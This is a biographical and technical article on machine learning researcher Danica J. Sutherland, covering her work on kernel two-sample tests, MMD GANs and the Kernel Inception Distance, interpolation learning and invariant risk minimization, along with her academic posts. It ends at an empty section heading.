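# Danica J. Sutherland: career and research in machine learning

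## The doctorate at Carnegie Mellon: learning from whole sets of data

Danica J. Sutherland is a machine learning researcher who mostly studies how to tell whether two collections of data differ and how a neural network's predictions change as it trains. She is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

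She wrote her undergraduate thesis at Swarthmore College in 2011 and her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, in 2016. She then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, and after that a non-tenure-track faculty member at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), before moving to UBC. Sutherland's website lists the posts in this order but gives no start or end dates. Her publication list offers a rough guide to the timing. The first conference paper it lists with Arthur Gretton, her supervisor in London, is from 2017, and the first with Nathan Srebro, with whom she worked in Chicago, is from 2020.

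### Kernels, and the distance between two sets of data

A kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that scores how similar two objects are. Not every similarity score qualifies. There has to be some list of features $\varphi(x)$, possibly an infinitely long one, such that the score equals the inner product of the two lists:

$$k(x, y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y) \rangle.$$

Kernels are useful because many learning methods need only the scores, not the features, so a researcher can use a very rich set of features without ever writing it down. The most popular example is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.

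Kernels also give a way to compare whole distributions. Average the features over one distribution, average them over the other, and measure how far apart the two averages lie. That distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\,\varphi(X) - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\,\varphi(Y) \right\|.$$

The kernel determines which differences between sets the MMD can detect. For example, the sets {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} have the same mean but different spreads. With $k(x,y) = xy$, the only feature is $x$, so the MMD measures only the difference in means. Both means are 0, so the squared MMD is 0. With $k(x,y) = xy + x^2y^2$, the features are $x$ and $x^2$, so the MMD also reflects the difference in spread. The feature averages are (0, 1) and (0, 4), and the squared MMD is $(4-1)^2 = 9$.

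This matters for two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. One common test computes the MMD between the samples and concludes that the distributions differ if the value exceeds a threshold, set to keep the rate of false alarms below, say, 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With the kernel $xy$, the power to detect a difference only in spread will hardly exceed the false-alarm rate, however much data the test uses. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only for identical distributions, so the test can in principle detect any difference. But with a limited sample, a badly chosen bandwidth can leave it with very little power.

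One more kernel comes up throughout her later work. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) compares two inputs by the gradients of a network's output $f$ with respect to its parameters $\theta$:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\, \nabla_\theta f(x')^{\mathsf T}.$$

A small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ roughly in proportion to $K(x, x')$, so the kernel shows how learning one example affects the outputs on others.

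### A recipe for learning on distributions

Most machine learning methods expect each example to be a fixed list of numbers. Sutherland's doctoral thesis, *Scalable, Flexible and Active Learning on Distributions* (2016), is about cases where each example is really a set: an image is a collection of patches, a galaxy cluster a collection of galaxies, an electoral district a collection of voters. One can always boil such a set down to a few summary statistics, but then somebody has to guess in advance which information is safe to throw away. The alternative is to treat every set as a sample from its own probability distribution and to learn from the distributions themselves. The recipe has four steps:

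1. Choose a distance between distributions. MMD is one option. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$, which is large when samples from $p$ often land where $q$ puts little probability.
2. Turn the distance $\rho$ into a kernel on distributions, usually $\exp(-\rho^2/2\sigma^2)$.
3. Estimate that kernel from the samples, since nobody observes the distributions directly.
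4. Feed the estimated scores to a standard kernel method, such as a support vector machine, to classify the sets or predict a number for each.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Sutherland estimates the KL divergence from nearest neighbours, which avoids having to estimate both densities, a hard task in more than a few dimensions. For each point in the first set, the estimator compares the distance to its near neighbours within that set with the distance to its near neighbours in the other set. The resulting table of scores is often not a valid kernel, because its matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which a table of inner products never has. The simplest repair is to set those eigenvalues to zero. In her experiments, repairing the scores of training and test examples together generally worked best, though on some problems the choice made little difference.

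### Making it scale: random Fourier features

The recipe requires a lot of computation when there are many training sets. With $N$ training sets, a kernel method works on an $N \times N$ matrix of scores, each estimated from two whole sets of points. For 15,000 training sets, the matrix has 225 million entries, and some of the repairs take time proportional to $N^3$.

In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way around this: replace the kernel's features with a short random list $z(x)$ of $D$ numbers, chosen so that $z(x)^{\mathsf T} z(y) \approx k(x,y)$. An ordinary linear method can then run on $N$ short lists, in time that usually grows only in proportion to $N$. This approach works for kernels that depend only on the difference $\Delta = x - y$. By Bochner's theorem, the Fourier transform of such a kernel (scaled so that $k(0) = 1$) is a probability distribution over frequencies.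 If frequencies $\omega$ are drawn at random from this distribution, the average of $\cos(\omega^{\mathsf T}\Delta)$ is close to $k(\Delta)$.

Two versions of these random Fourier features are in use. The paired version takes a sine and a cosine of each frequency:

$$\tilde z(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big[\sin(\omega_1^{\mathsf T}x),\ \cos(\omega_1^{\mathsf T}x),\ \dots,\ \sin(\omega_{D/2}^{\mathsf T}x),\ \cos(\omega_{D/2}^{\mathsf T}x)\big].$$

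The shifted version takes only cosines, each with a random offset $b_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$:

$$\breve z(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big[\cos(\omega_1^{\mathsf T}x + b_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_D^{\mathsf T}x + b_D)\big].$$

Both versions give the right kernel value on average. For the same length $D$, the shifted version samples twice as many frequencies, which should help, but its offsets add noise. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and hardly anyone seems to have considered the question. In *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, Sutherland and Schneider (2015) checked the first 100 papers a search found citing the 2007 proposal. Fifteen used the paired version, 14 used the shifted one, and 28 did not specify. None mentioned that there was a choice. All three software libraries they knew of, including the widely used scikit-learn, implemented the shifted version.

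They settled the matter by working out the variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \tfrac{1}{D}\big[1 + k(2\Delta) - 2k(\Delta)^2\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shifted}} = \tfrac{1}{D}\big[1 + \tfrac12 k(2\Delta) - k(\Delta)^2\big].$$

For the Gaussian kernel, $k(2\Delta) = k(\Delta)^4$, so the paired variance simplifies to $(1 - k(\Delta)^2)^2/D$. At every distance, this is smaller than the variance of the shifted version, which was the more common choice. The gap is widest for points close together. When $x = y$, the paired version is exact, since $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$, while the shifted version still has variance $1/(2D)$.

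In a one-dimensional experiment in the thesis, the mean squared error was about $0.66/D$ for the paired features and $0.83/D$ for the shifted ones, a modest reduction of a fifth that requires no extra computation. The paired version is more accurate wherever $k(2\Delta) < 2k(\Delta)^2$. Sutherland proves that this covers several other popular kernels, including the Laplacian, but it does not cover every kernel. The abstract of a Sandia National Laboratories report on the same project, *(Active) Learning on Groups of Data with Information-Theoretic Estimators*, omits the condition and calls one version "strictly superior", which overstates the result.

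Random features can be extended from points to sets by averaging them over all points in a set. The distance between two such averages approximates the MMD between the sets. Other distances need more work. In *Linear-Time Learning on Distributions with Approximate Kernel Embeddings*, Sutherland, Oliva and colleagues (2016) built the first random features for kernels based on three common non-Euclidean distances: total variation, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon. Their method maps each density to a group of functions whose Euclidean distance matches the desired one, describes those functions by a finite number of coefficients, and then applies random Fourier features to the coefficients.

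In one test, the task was to estimate the number of components, from 1 to 10, in a mixture of Gaussian distributions, given 200 or 800 points from it. The new features led to lower errors than MMD, and both did much better than the textbook procedure of fitting mixtures of various sizes and choosing one by a statistical criterion. The exact KL kernel was too slow to run on 16,000 training sets of 800 points each. But the new features require estimating the density of every set and integrating over it numerically, and both steps become difficult as the number of dimensions rises.

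### Weighing galaxy clusters

The most thorough application came from cosmology. Galaxy clusters are the heaviest objects that gravity holds together, and the number of clusters at each mass is a sensitive test of cosmological theories. Most of that mass is dark matter, so astronomers have to infer it. One classical method uses the speeds of the galaxies, because in a settled cluster the spread of velocities $\sigma_v$ grows with the mass $M$ roughly as $M^{1/3}$. Fritz Zwicky used this reasoning in 1933 to argue that the Coma cluster contains dark matter. But real clusters are often unsettled. When one cluster is merging with another, its velocity distribution becomes wide and flat, and this relation gives too high a mass.

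The shape of the distribution therefore carries information that $\sigma_v$ discards, and the recipe is meant for this kind of problem. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Dynamical Mass Measurements of Galaxy Clusters*, Ntampaka, Trac and colleagues (2014) tried it on simulated clusters, whose true masses are known. Michelle Ntampaka, then at Carnegie Mellon's cosmology centre, led the study, and Sutherland was a co-author. They took 5,028 clusters of at least $10^{14}$ solar masses (in cosmologists' scaled units) from a large public simulation called MultiDark. An astronomer sees a cluster from only one side and can measure velocities only along the line of sight, so the team generated 15,000 such views for training, with extra views of the rare heavy clusters to even out the distribution of masses. Each training example was a set of galaxy velocities, often only a few dozen, paired with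 the cluster's mass.

The method followed the four steps: KL divergence, a Gaussian-type kernel based on it, the nearest-neighbour estimate, and support vector regression to predict the logarithm of the mass. The team trained on nine tenths of the clusters and predicted the rest, rotating which tenth was held out. They kept all views of a cluster on the same side of the split, because otherwise the method could have scored well by recognising clusters whose other views were in the training data.

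They measured the fractional error, $(M_{\text{predicted}} - M)/M$, and reported the width of the range containing the middle 68% of errors. The standard relation gave a width of 0.87. Correcting it with one more statistic, kurtosis, which measures how peaked or flat the distribution is, reduced the width to 0.74. Learning from the whole distribution reduced it to 0.46. Adding each galaxy's position, scaled by the cluster's radius, raised it again to 0.68, hardly better than adding random numbers.

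This first study assumed that the astronomer knows which galaxies belong to the cluster. In practice, some galaxies that appear to be members lie in front of the cluster or behind it. Ntampaka, Trac and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption in *Dynamical Mass Measurements of Contaminated Galaxy Clusters Using Machine Learning*. They took every galaxy inside a cylinder around the cluster's centre, then repeatedly discarded those with outlying velocities. The table combines the widths from the two studies with the root mean squared errors in the logarithm of the mass that Sutherland reports for the same two settings.

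| | Members known: width | Members known: log-mass error | With interlopers: width | With interlopers: log-mass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling relation | 0.87 | 0.180 | 2.13 | 0.434 |
| Learning on distributions | 0.46 | 0.118 | 0.67 | 0.177 |

Comparison with the figure of 2.13 somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because astronomers have better ways to remove interlopers than a cylinder and a cut. Ntampaka and colleagues expect the standard relation to give a figure between 0.87 and 2.13 when one of these better methods is used. It is more telling that the learned method's 0.67 on contaminated clusters still beat the standard relation's 0.87 on perfectly clean ones.

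The method tends to underestimate the masses of the heaviest clusters, because it has few or no heavier examples to learn from. The training and test clusters also come from the same simulation, with one simulated galaxy for each sufficiently heavy clump of dark matter, so the tests did not measure how well the method would work on real observations. *A Robust and Efficient Deep Learning Method for Dynamical Mass Measurements* (2019) cites the twofold reduction in scatter and applies deep learning to the same task.

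The approach also worked on sets of photons reaching a backpack-sized radiation detector. Small sensors measure photon energies so poorly that counting photons usually beats more elaborate methods. In work described in the thesis, Sutherland, Jay Jin and others used the energies outside a suspicious range to predict how many photons should fall inside it, and treated a surplus as a sign of a radioactive source. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, this method detected most of 40 simulated source types more reliably than counting did.

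### Choosing where to look

The methods described so far work on data that have already been collected. The last research chapter of the thesis is about choosing what to measure when each measurement takes effort or money. For example, a boat can test the water at single points, and the aim is to find polluted regions with as few tests as possible. No single reading settles whether a region is polluted, because pollution here means a pattern over an area, just as a vortex shows up only across many wind readings. Sutherland developed a method for this with Yifei Ma, Roman Garnett and Jeff Schneider, and they named it active pointillistic pattern search, after the painters who built scenes out of dots. The user supplies a list of candidate regions and a classifier that gives the probability that a region shows the pattern. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that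 also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, fills in the values between the points measured so far. The method then picks the next point to increase the expected number of regions that very probably match. Earlier work by Ma, Garnett and Schneider could handle only patterns of the form "the average here exceeds a threshold", but the new method accepts any classifier. They tested it on environmental monitoring, election results and the search for vortices.

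### The people behind the work

Schneider supervised the doctorate and chaired the thesis committee, whose other members were Barnabás Póczos, Maria-Florina Balcan and Gretton. Sutherland recalls in her acknowledgements that she arrived without a research agenda and joined a project Schneider had already started, which applied "this crazy idea of distribution kernels" to computer vision. She credits him with asking the questions that showed her when she had gone in a bad direction. He also co-wrote the random-features analysis, the galaxy studies and the pattern search with her.

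Sutherland writes that Póczos would basically have been a second advisor if he had not still been a postdoc when she started. He contributed most visibly to the third step of the recipe. With Schneider and others, he had extended the nearest-neighbour estimator from the KL divergence to a wider family of distances, and the group used those estimates in its early work on image classification. Another lab member, Junier Oliva, "always knew the right way to think about something when I got ...", Sutherland writes. He and Sutherland contributed equally to the paper on linear-time learning. The middle stage of the paper's method, which turns functions into finite lists of coefficients, comes from one of his earlier methods.

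Gretton, of University College London, was the committee's external member. He and his colleagues developed much of the theory of MMD tests that the thesis builds on. When Sutherland finished, she and Gretton had worked together closely for only about six months, on a chapter about choosing kernels for two-sample tests that they later published with several others. She wrote that she was "very excited to move on to a postdoc with him".

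## The postdoc in London and the post in Chicago: comparing distributions and explaining generalization

The thesis chapter on choosing kernels grew into *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, by Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), her first paper from London. Gretton's group at the Gatsby Unit works on kernel methods. The paper lists Sutherland at both Gatsby and Carnegie Mellon, and her co-authors were from those two institutions and Berkeley.

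### Choosing the kernel by test power

The power of a test with a Gaussian kernel depends on the bandwidth, which researchers most often set to the median distance between the points. Sutherland and her co-authors wanted to choose the kernel that gives the test the most power, so they needed a formula for power that a computer could maximize.

Suppose each sample has $m$ points. The test estimates the squared MMD, multiplies it by $m$, and reports a difference if the result exceeds a threshold $c$. To find $c$, one shuffles all the points into two random groups many times, repeats the calculation for each shuffle, and takes the value that only, say, 5% of the shuffles exceed. When the distributions really differ, the estimate is approximately normal around the true $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, with some variance $V_m$. The power is therefore about

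$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_m}} - \frac{c}{m\sqrt{V_m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since $\Phi$ always increases, the best kernel is the one that makes the bracket largest. The variance $V_m$ shrinks like $1/m$, while $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ and $c$ settle down to constants. So the first term grows like $\sqrt m$ and the second shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. With enough data only the first matters, which gives the rule: choose the kernel that maximizes the estimated $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ divided by its estimated standard deviation. When the sample is small relative to the difference, the second term still counts and the rule is only a rough guide.

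An older heuristic was to maximize the MMD alone. One problem is that multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies both the squared MMD and its standard deviation by 100, so their ratio and the test are unchanged. Whatever the criterion, one has to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on another. Otherwise the kernel will fit chance differences and the test will raise more false alarms.

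Sutherland and colleagues tried the rule on two grids of Gaussian blobs that differed only in the blobs' shape. The median rule always gave too large a bandwidth, and maximizing the MMD alone often gave one that left the test with little power. Maximizing the ratio was close to optimal.

They then tested handwritten digits from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce examples resembling its training data, in this case the standard MNIST data set. Its developers had called the digits "completely indistinguishable" from real ones, and human annotators could tell them apart only 52.4% of the time. But small pixel-level artefacts made the images trivial to distinguish, so Sutherland and colleagues made the problem harder by turning every pixel black or white. With a Gaussian kernel that had a separate learned weight for each pixel, the p-value never exceeded 0.001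 in 100 tests on different samples. With a single optimized bandwidth instead, power at the 1% level was 57%, and with the median rule it was 42%.

The learned kernel also gave some idea of what was wrong. Its weights were large around the edges of the images and along a vertical line in the centre. The GAN slightly overproduced slanted 1s and underproduced upright ones, although it seemed to make about the right number of 1s overall. A person looking at individual images would be unlikely to notice this, since each image looks fine.

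### MMD GANs and the Kernel Inception Distance

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the critic, or discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator, in turn, learns to make images that are harder to distinguish. In an MMD GAN, the critic turns each image into a list of features, and the generator learns to reduce the MMD between the features of real and generated images.

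Each training step uses a gradient computed from a small batch of images. Such gradients are noisy, which is tolerable if they are right on average, but a biased gradient can lead training to the wrong answer. In 2017, Marc Bellemare and colleagues showed that this can happen with the Wasserstein distance, a popular alternative to the MMD. They claimed that the energy distance, a special case of the MMD, avoids the problem.

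In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) found that both kinds of GAN have unbiased gradients when the critic is fixed. Bellemare and colleagues had assumed in their proof that an average and a derivative could be exchanged, and the new paper proved this for nearly all feedforward networks in use. In practice, however, the critic is learned from a finite sample, while the generator is supposed to minimize the distance measured by the best possible critic. On fresh data the learned critic cannot, on average, do better than the best one, so the estimated distance tends to be too small, and the gradients are almost certainly biased too for both kinds of GAN. Small batches do not cause this bias, and it disappears as the critic improves.

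MMD GANs do keep one advantage over Wasserstein GANs. If the critic is fixed, matching the real distribution is always optimal for an MMD GAN's generator, although other solutions may tie with it. This can fail with a Wasserstein critic. Suppose all the real data sit at 0 and the generator outputs some $q > 0$. The critic might learn $f(t) = t$. If its training stopped there, the generator could keep improving its score by moving past 0 towards minus infinity.

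The best-known product of the paper is a way of scoring image generators, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It starts from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues had introduced in 2017. Both scores pass real and generated images through Inception, a trained image classifier, and compare the two sets of internal features. FID fits a Gaussian to each set and measures the distance between the Gaussians. KID is the squared MMD with the kernel

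$$k(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\mathsf T}y + 1\right)^3,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, 2,048. The cube makes KID sensitive to skewness as well as to means and variances. It also needs no Gaussian assumption, which suits these features poorly: they are never negative, and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

KID's main advantage is that its estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average at any sample size, while FID has no unbiased estimator. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the true distance should be about zero. The KID estimate was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 and falling with 10,000. FID's bias also varies with the model, so it can distort rankings. The researchers constructed an example in which FID reliably ranked two distributions in the wrong order even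 with 50,000 samples. The estimates varied so little from one set of samples to the next that a user would have had no warning of the error.

They also used KID during training, comparing the current generator with an earlier version and halving the learning rate after three failures to improve. On photographs of bedrooms, an MMD GAN scored a KID of 0.091 and a Wasserstein GAN 0.370 when both used small critics (lower is better). With larger critics, the scores were 0.028 and 0.039. Much of the benefit was in computing time, because the small critics ran about twice as fast.

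Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, but KID works on images from any generator. FID remains the more common choice. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes FID as "commonly used" but credits the 2018 paper with demonstrating that KID is better. The argument that KID is better is mostly about the statistics of estimating the score. Both scores depend on the same Inception features, so neither can detect a flaw that those features miss.

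### Deep kernels for harder data

The tests in the 2016 paper used fairly simple kernels. A Gaussian kernel treats every region of the data alike, so it has trouble when the distributions differ in one way here and another way there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, kept the power rule but put a neural network inside the kernel. By then Sutherland was at TTIC, but the collaboration still ran through Gretton and the Gatsby Unit, with Feng Liu and others in Sydney. Their kernel is

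$$k_\omega(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x), \phi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_\omega$ is a network that extracts features, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data. The small number $\epsilon$ ensures that $q$ can still separate two different inputs if the network gives them the same features, so the MMD remains zero only for identical distributions.

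A kernel with hundreds of thousands of parameters could just fit quirks of the training sample. The 2016 paper had offered no guarantee against this, even for a single bandwidth. Liu and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, the estimated ratio converges to the true one across a family of kernels at once. If the family has a unique best kernel, the chosen kernel converges to it. The proof assumes that the optimizer finds the maximum, which no one can guarantee for a deep network.

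They also showed that a popular alternative is an MMD test with a very crude kernel. The alternative trains a classifier to separate the two samples and checks whether its accuracy on new data beats 50%. The corresponding kernel uses only which side of the classifier's decision boundary each point falls on, and the MMD then equals the distance between the accuracy and 50%.

The table gives the power of each test at a 5% false-alarm rate for three of the data sets. The Higgs data come from simulated particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, described by four measurements that barely distinguish the two kinds. The second task compares real MNIST digits with digits from a GAN. The third compares the CIFAR-10 test images with those of CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a new test set of the same kind.

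| Test | Higgs, 5,000 samples | MNIST, 400 images | CIFAR-10.1, 1,031 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel averages at selected points | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Kernel averages at selected frequencies | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's average score | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| MMD, optimized Gaussian kernel | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| MMD, deep kernel | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

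The deep kernel's gain is large on images, but on the Higgs data it was not significantly better than an optimized Gaussian kernel. To see where the gain came from, Liu and colleagues trained the same deep kernel for classification instead of test power. Mean test power over four data sets dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, so the training objective matters a lot.

Image classifiers do worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and the reason is disputed. One possibility is that the new images are subtly different. CIFAR-10.1's creators had used a classifier to look for a difference and found none. The deep kernel test found one in about three quarters of the trials, though this does not establish how much of the drop in accuracy the difference explains.

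Sutherland's website lists two papers from 2025 on these tests. DUAL is about learning a diverse set of kernels and combining them in one test. The other, a preprint, deals with samples of unequal size, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed equal sizes in their analysis.

### Chicago: fitting the noise and still predicting well

TTIC is an independent graduate institute for computer science on the University of Chicago's campus. Sutherland describes her post as "affiliated with Nati Srebro", a learning theorist there. Her first paper with him was about why large neural networks often predict well on new data even when they fit their training data perfectly, including its random errors. Readers of older textbooks would expect such networks to predict poorly.

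The main tool for explaining good predictions is uniform convergence. Let $L_S(w)$ be the error of a predictor $w$ on the training sample and $L_D(w)$ its expected error on new data. Instead of analysing the one predictor that an algorithm finds, one bounds the worst gap over a whole class $\mathcal W$ that contains it:

$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal W} |L_D(w) - L_S(w)| \le \varepsilon.$$

If every predictor in the class has a small gap between training error and expected error, so does the one the algorithm picks. This argument is harder to use in interpolation learning, where the predictor fits the training data exactly. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, so even an ideal predictor with training error $L_S = 0$ has a gap of $\sigma^2$. A bound that is too large by a factor of two therefore cannot show that the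 error approaches the best possible value, although such a bound would normally be respectable. Mikhail Belkin, a prominent researcher on interpolation, said in a 2019 talk that sufficiently tight bounds did not exist and that there was "no reason they should exist".

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, examined the question in a model simple enough to solve, a linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of junk features. Each junk feature has a tiny variance and no relation to the label. Many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest norm fits the noise by putting a small weight on each of the many junk features, whose contributions cancel out on a new example. Its predictions therefore behave like those of ordinary regularized regression on the useful features, and its error approaches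 $\sigma^2$ as the sample grows.

Standard uniform convergence cannot explain this success. If the class contains all weight vectors with norm no larger than this solution's, the worst gap goes to infinity. Shrinking the class to the predictors the algorithm typically produces does not help either. If we reverse the signs of all the junk features in a training set, the new set is just as likely as the old one, so the predictor learned from it belongs in the class, and its expected error is close to $\sigma^2$. But on the original set, it predicts the noise with the wrong sign. Where the noise is $+1$, its prediction is off by 2, and squaring gives an error of about $4\sigma^2$. The gap is therefore at least $3\sigma^2$, when it should be $\sigma^2$.

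The troublesome predictor does well on new data and badly on the training set, so there is little need to guard against it. Zhou and colleagues therefore considered only predictors with zero training error. In the junk-features model, they proved that among such predictors with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, the worst expected error approaches exactly $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. With $\alpha = 1$, this explains why the minimum-norm solution works. A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum has an error of at most $1.21\sigma^2$, which is reassuring because training rarely finds the exact minimum outside linear regression.

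This notion of uniform convergence is weaker than the usual one, since the class now depends on the training sample, but learning theorists have used it for noiseless problems since the 1980s. A more serious limitation was that the proof covered only one artificial model, with infinitely many junk features for each sample size. Sutherland and her coauthors conjectured that a similar bound holds much more widely, so that an interpolator with norm at most $B$ should have an error of at most about $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The closest earlier result had the same form, but its constant was 200,000 times a power of $\log n$, and here the constant has to be 1.

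In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture for linear regression on Gaussian features with any covariance. Sutherland had moved to UBC by this time, and Frederic Koehler, then at MIT, had joined the group. Their theorem bounds the worst error of an interpolator in any compact class, not only those defined by the usual norm. The bound depends on the class's Gaussian width, which measures how far the class extends in a random direction on average. Roughly, the error is at most the squared width, adjusted for the features' covariance, divided by $n$.

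Koehler and colleagues used this theorem to recover the known conditions under which minimum-norm regression succeeds. They also used it to prove that basis pursuit, which picks the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, can reach the best possible error with noisy labels and Gaussian features. They believed this was the first such proof. The result requires the number of features to grow faster than exponentially with the number of examples, so it is not a practical recommendation.

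Uniform convergence can explain interpolation, at least in linear models with Gaussian features. The authors expected that the Gaussian assumption could be removed but did not prove it, and they left open the case of deep networks, which had prompted the question. The group turned to generalized linear models in 2022, and a journal paper unifying interpolation with regularized regression appeared in 2024. As of January 2026, Sutherland's publication list has nothing newer on the subject.

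### When an invariance method finds the wrong thing

Sutherland's second paper with Srebro, which came out between the two on interpolation, dealt with a different failure of generalization. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A classifier can do well on these by using the background, but it may then misclassify a cow on a beach. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different countries, to find features $\varphi$ for which the same final prediction rule is optimal in every environment. These features should exclude the background, because its relation to the label varies between environments.

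That search is hard to carry out, so the practical version, IRMv1, allows only linear rules on top of the features. This reduces to a single multiplier, $w$, and a penalty pushes the features towards a state in which $w = 1$ is optimal everywhere:

$$\min_\varphi \sum_e L_e(\varphi) + \lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1} L_e(w \cdot \varphi)\big|^2.$$

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) used a very small example to show that the two versions are not interchangeable, although researchers had often treated them as if they were.

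The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the two inputs are noisy copies of it. $X_1$, like the shape of the animal, is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. $X_2$, like the background, is wrong with a probability $\beta$ that varies between environments. The two training environments have $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and the test environment has $\beta = 0.9$, so $X_2$ is usually wrong there. The table gives the squared-error losses for infinite data, with the linear version's constraint enforced exactly.

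| Method | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores $X_2$ and performs equally well everywhere. Linear IRM relies on $X_2$ even more than ordinary training does, because its constraint checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help. For the symmetric predictors that matter here, this gives two quadratic equations in two unknowns, with four solutions. Two of them, always predicting 0 and using $X_1$ alone, are invariant. The other two are spurious, and one of these has the lowest training loss. Adding environments does not rule out the spurious solutions, because a predictor that satisfies the constraint for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them. The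 method makes the same choice however many environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 are added.

The failure was milder with real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained them on coloured MNIST digits, where shape corresponds to $X_1$ and colour to $X_2$. On the original IRM benchmark, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training. On the counterexample, the two performed about equally, and IRMv1 did visibly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately. The paper also gives an example in which full IRM fails because, of two invariant predictors, the one with the lower training loss has the higher worst-case loss.

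Léon Bottou, a co-author of IRM, worked out exactly when the two-input counterexample arises, and Kamath and colleagues credit him for it. Others had reached similar conclusions by a different route. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives conditions under which IRM can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) offers a replacement called MRI. On one version of the coloured digits, MRI's best test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ordinary training, so IRMv1 still improved on ordinary training. Sutherland lists no later paper on IRM, but she has continued to work on invariance through conditional independence, with Gretton among others, including a paper in 2025.

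## The University of British Columbia and Amii: research group, students and public service

Sutherland moved from Chicago to Vancouver in late December 2020 to become an assistant professor at UBC. The pandemic had delayed her work permit, so she started nearly six months later than planned, according to UBC Computer Science's *New Assistant Professor blends machine learning and stats* (2021). By April 2021 she was supervising two doctoral and three master's students, although she had not yet been on campus. She was still an assistant professor in May 2026, according to UBC Computer Science's *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2026). UBC's machine learning website lists her as an associate professor, but it lists outdated ranks for several of her colleagues.

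### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, helps run Canada's national AI strategy. The chairs programme began in 2017 as part of that strategy, to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. Each chair comes with dedicated research funding, which lasts five years according to the University of Toronto, and the holder keeps an ordinary university post. When Sutherland received hers in June 2021, she called the strategy "a big part of why Canada is such a driving force in AI research".

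CIFAR renewed her chair on 21 May 2026. It appointed or renewed 42 chairs that day, with $24 million in funding, bringing the total to 143 (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

Every chair holder must belong to one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to CAIDA, UBC's centre for AI research, this is why Sutherland, who works in Vancouver, is affiliated with Amii. The institute need not be the nearest one, as Jeff Clune, who is also at UBC, holds his chair through Vector.

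### Teaching and finished theses

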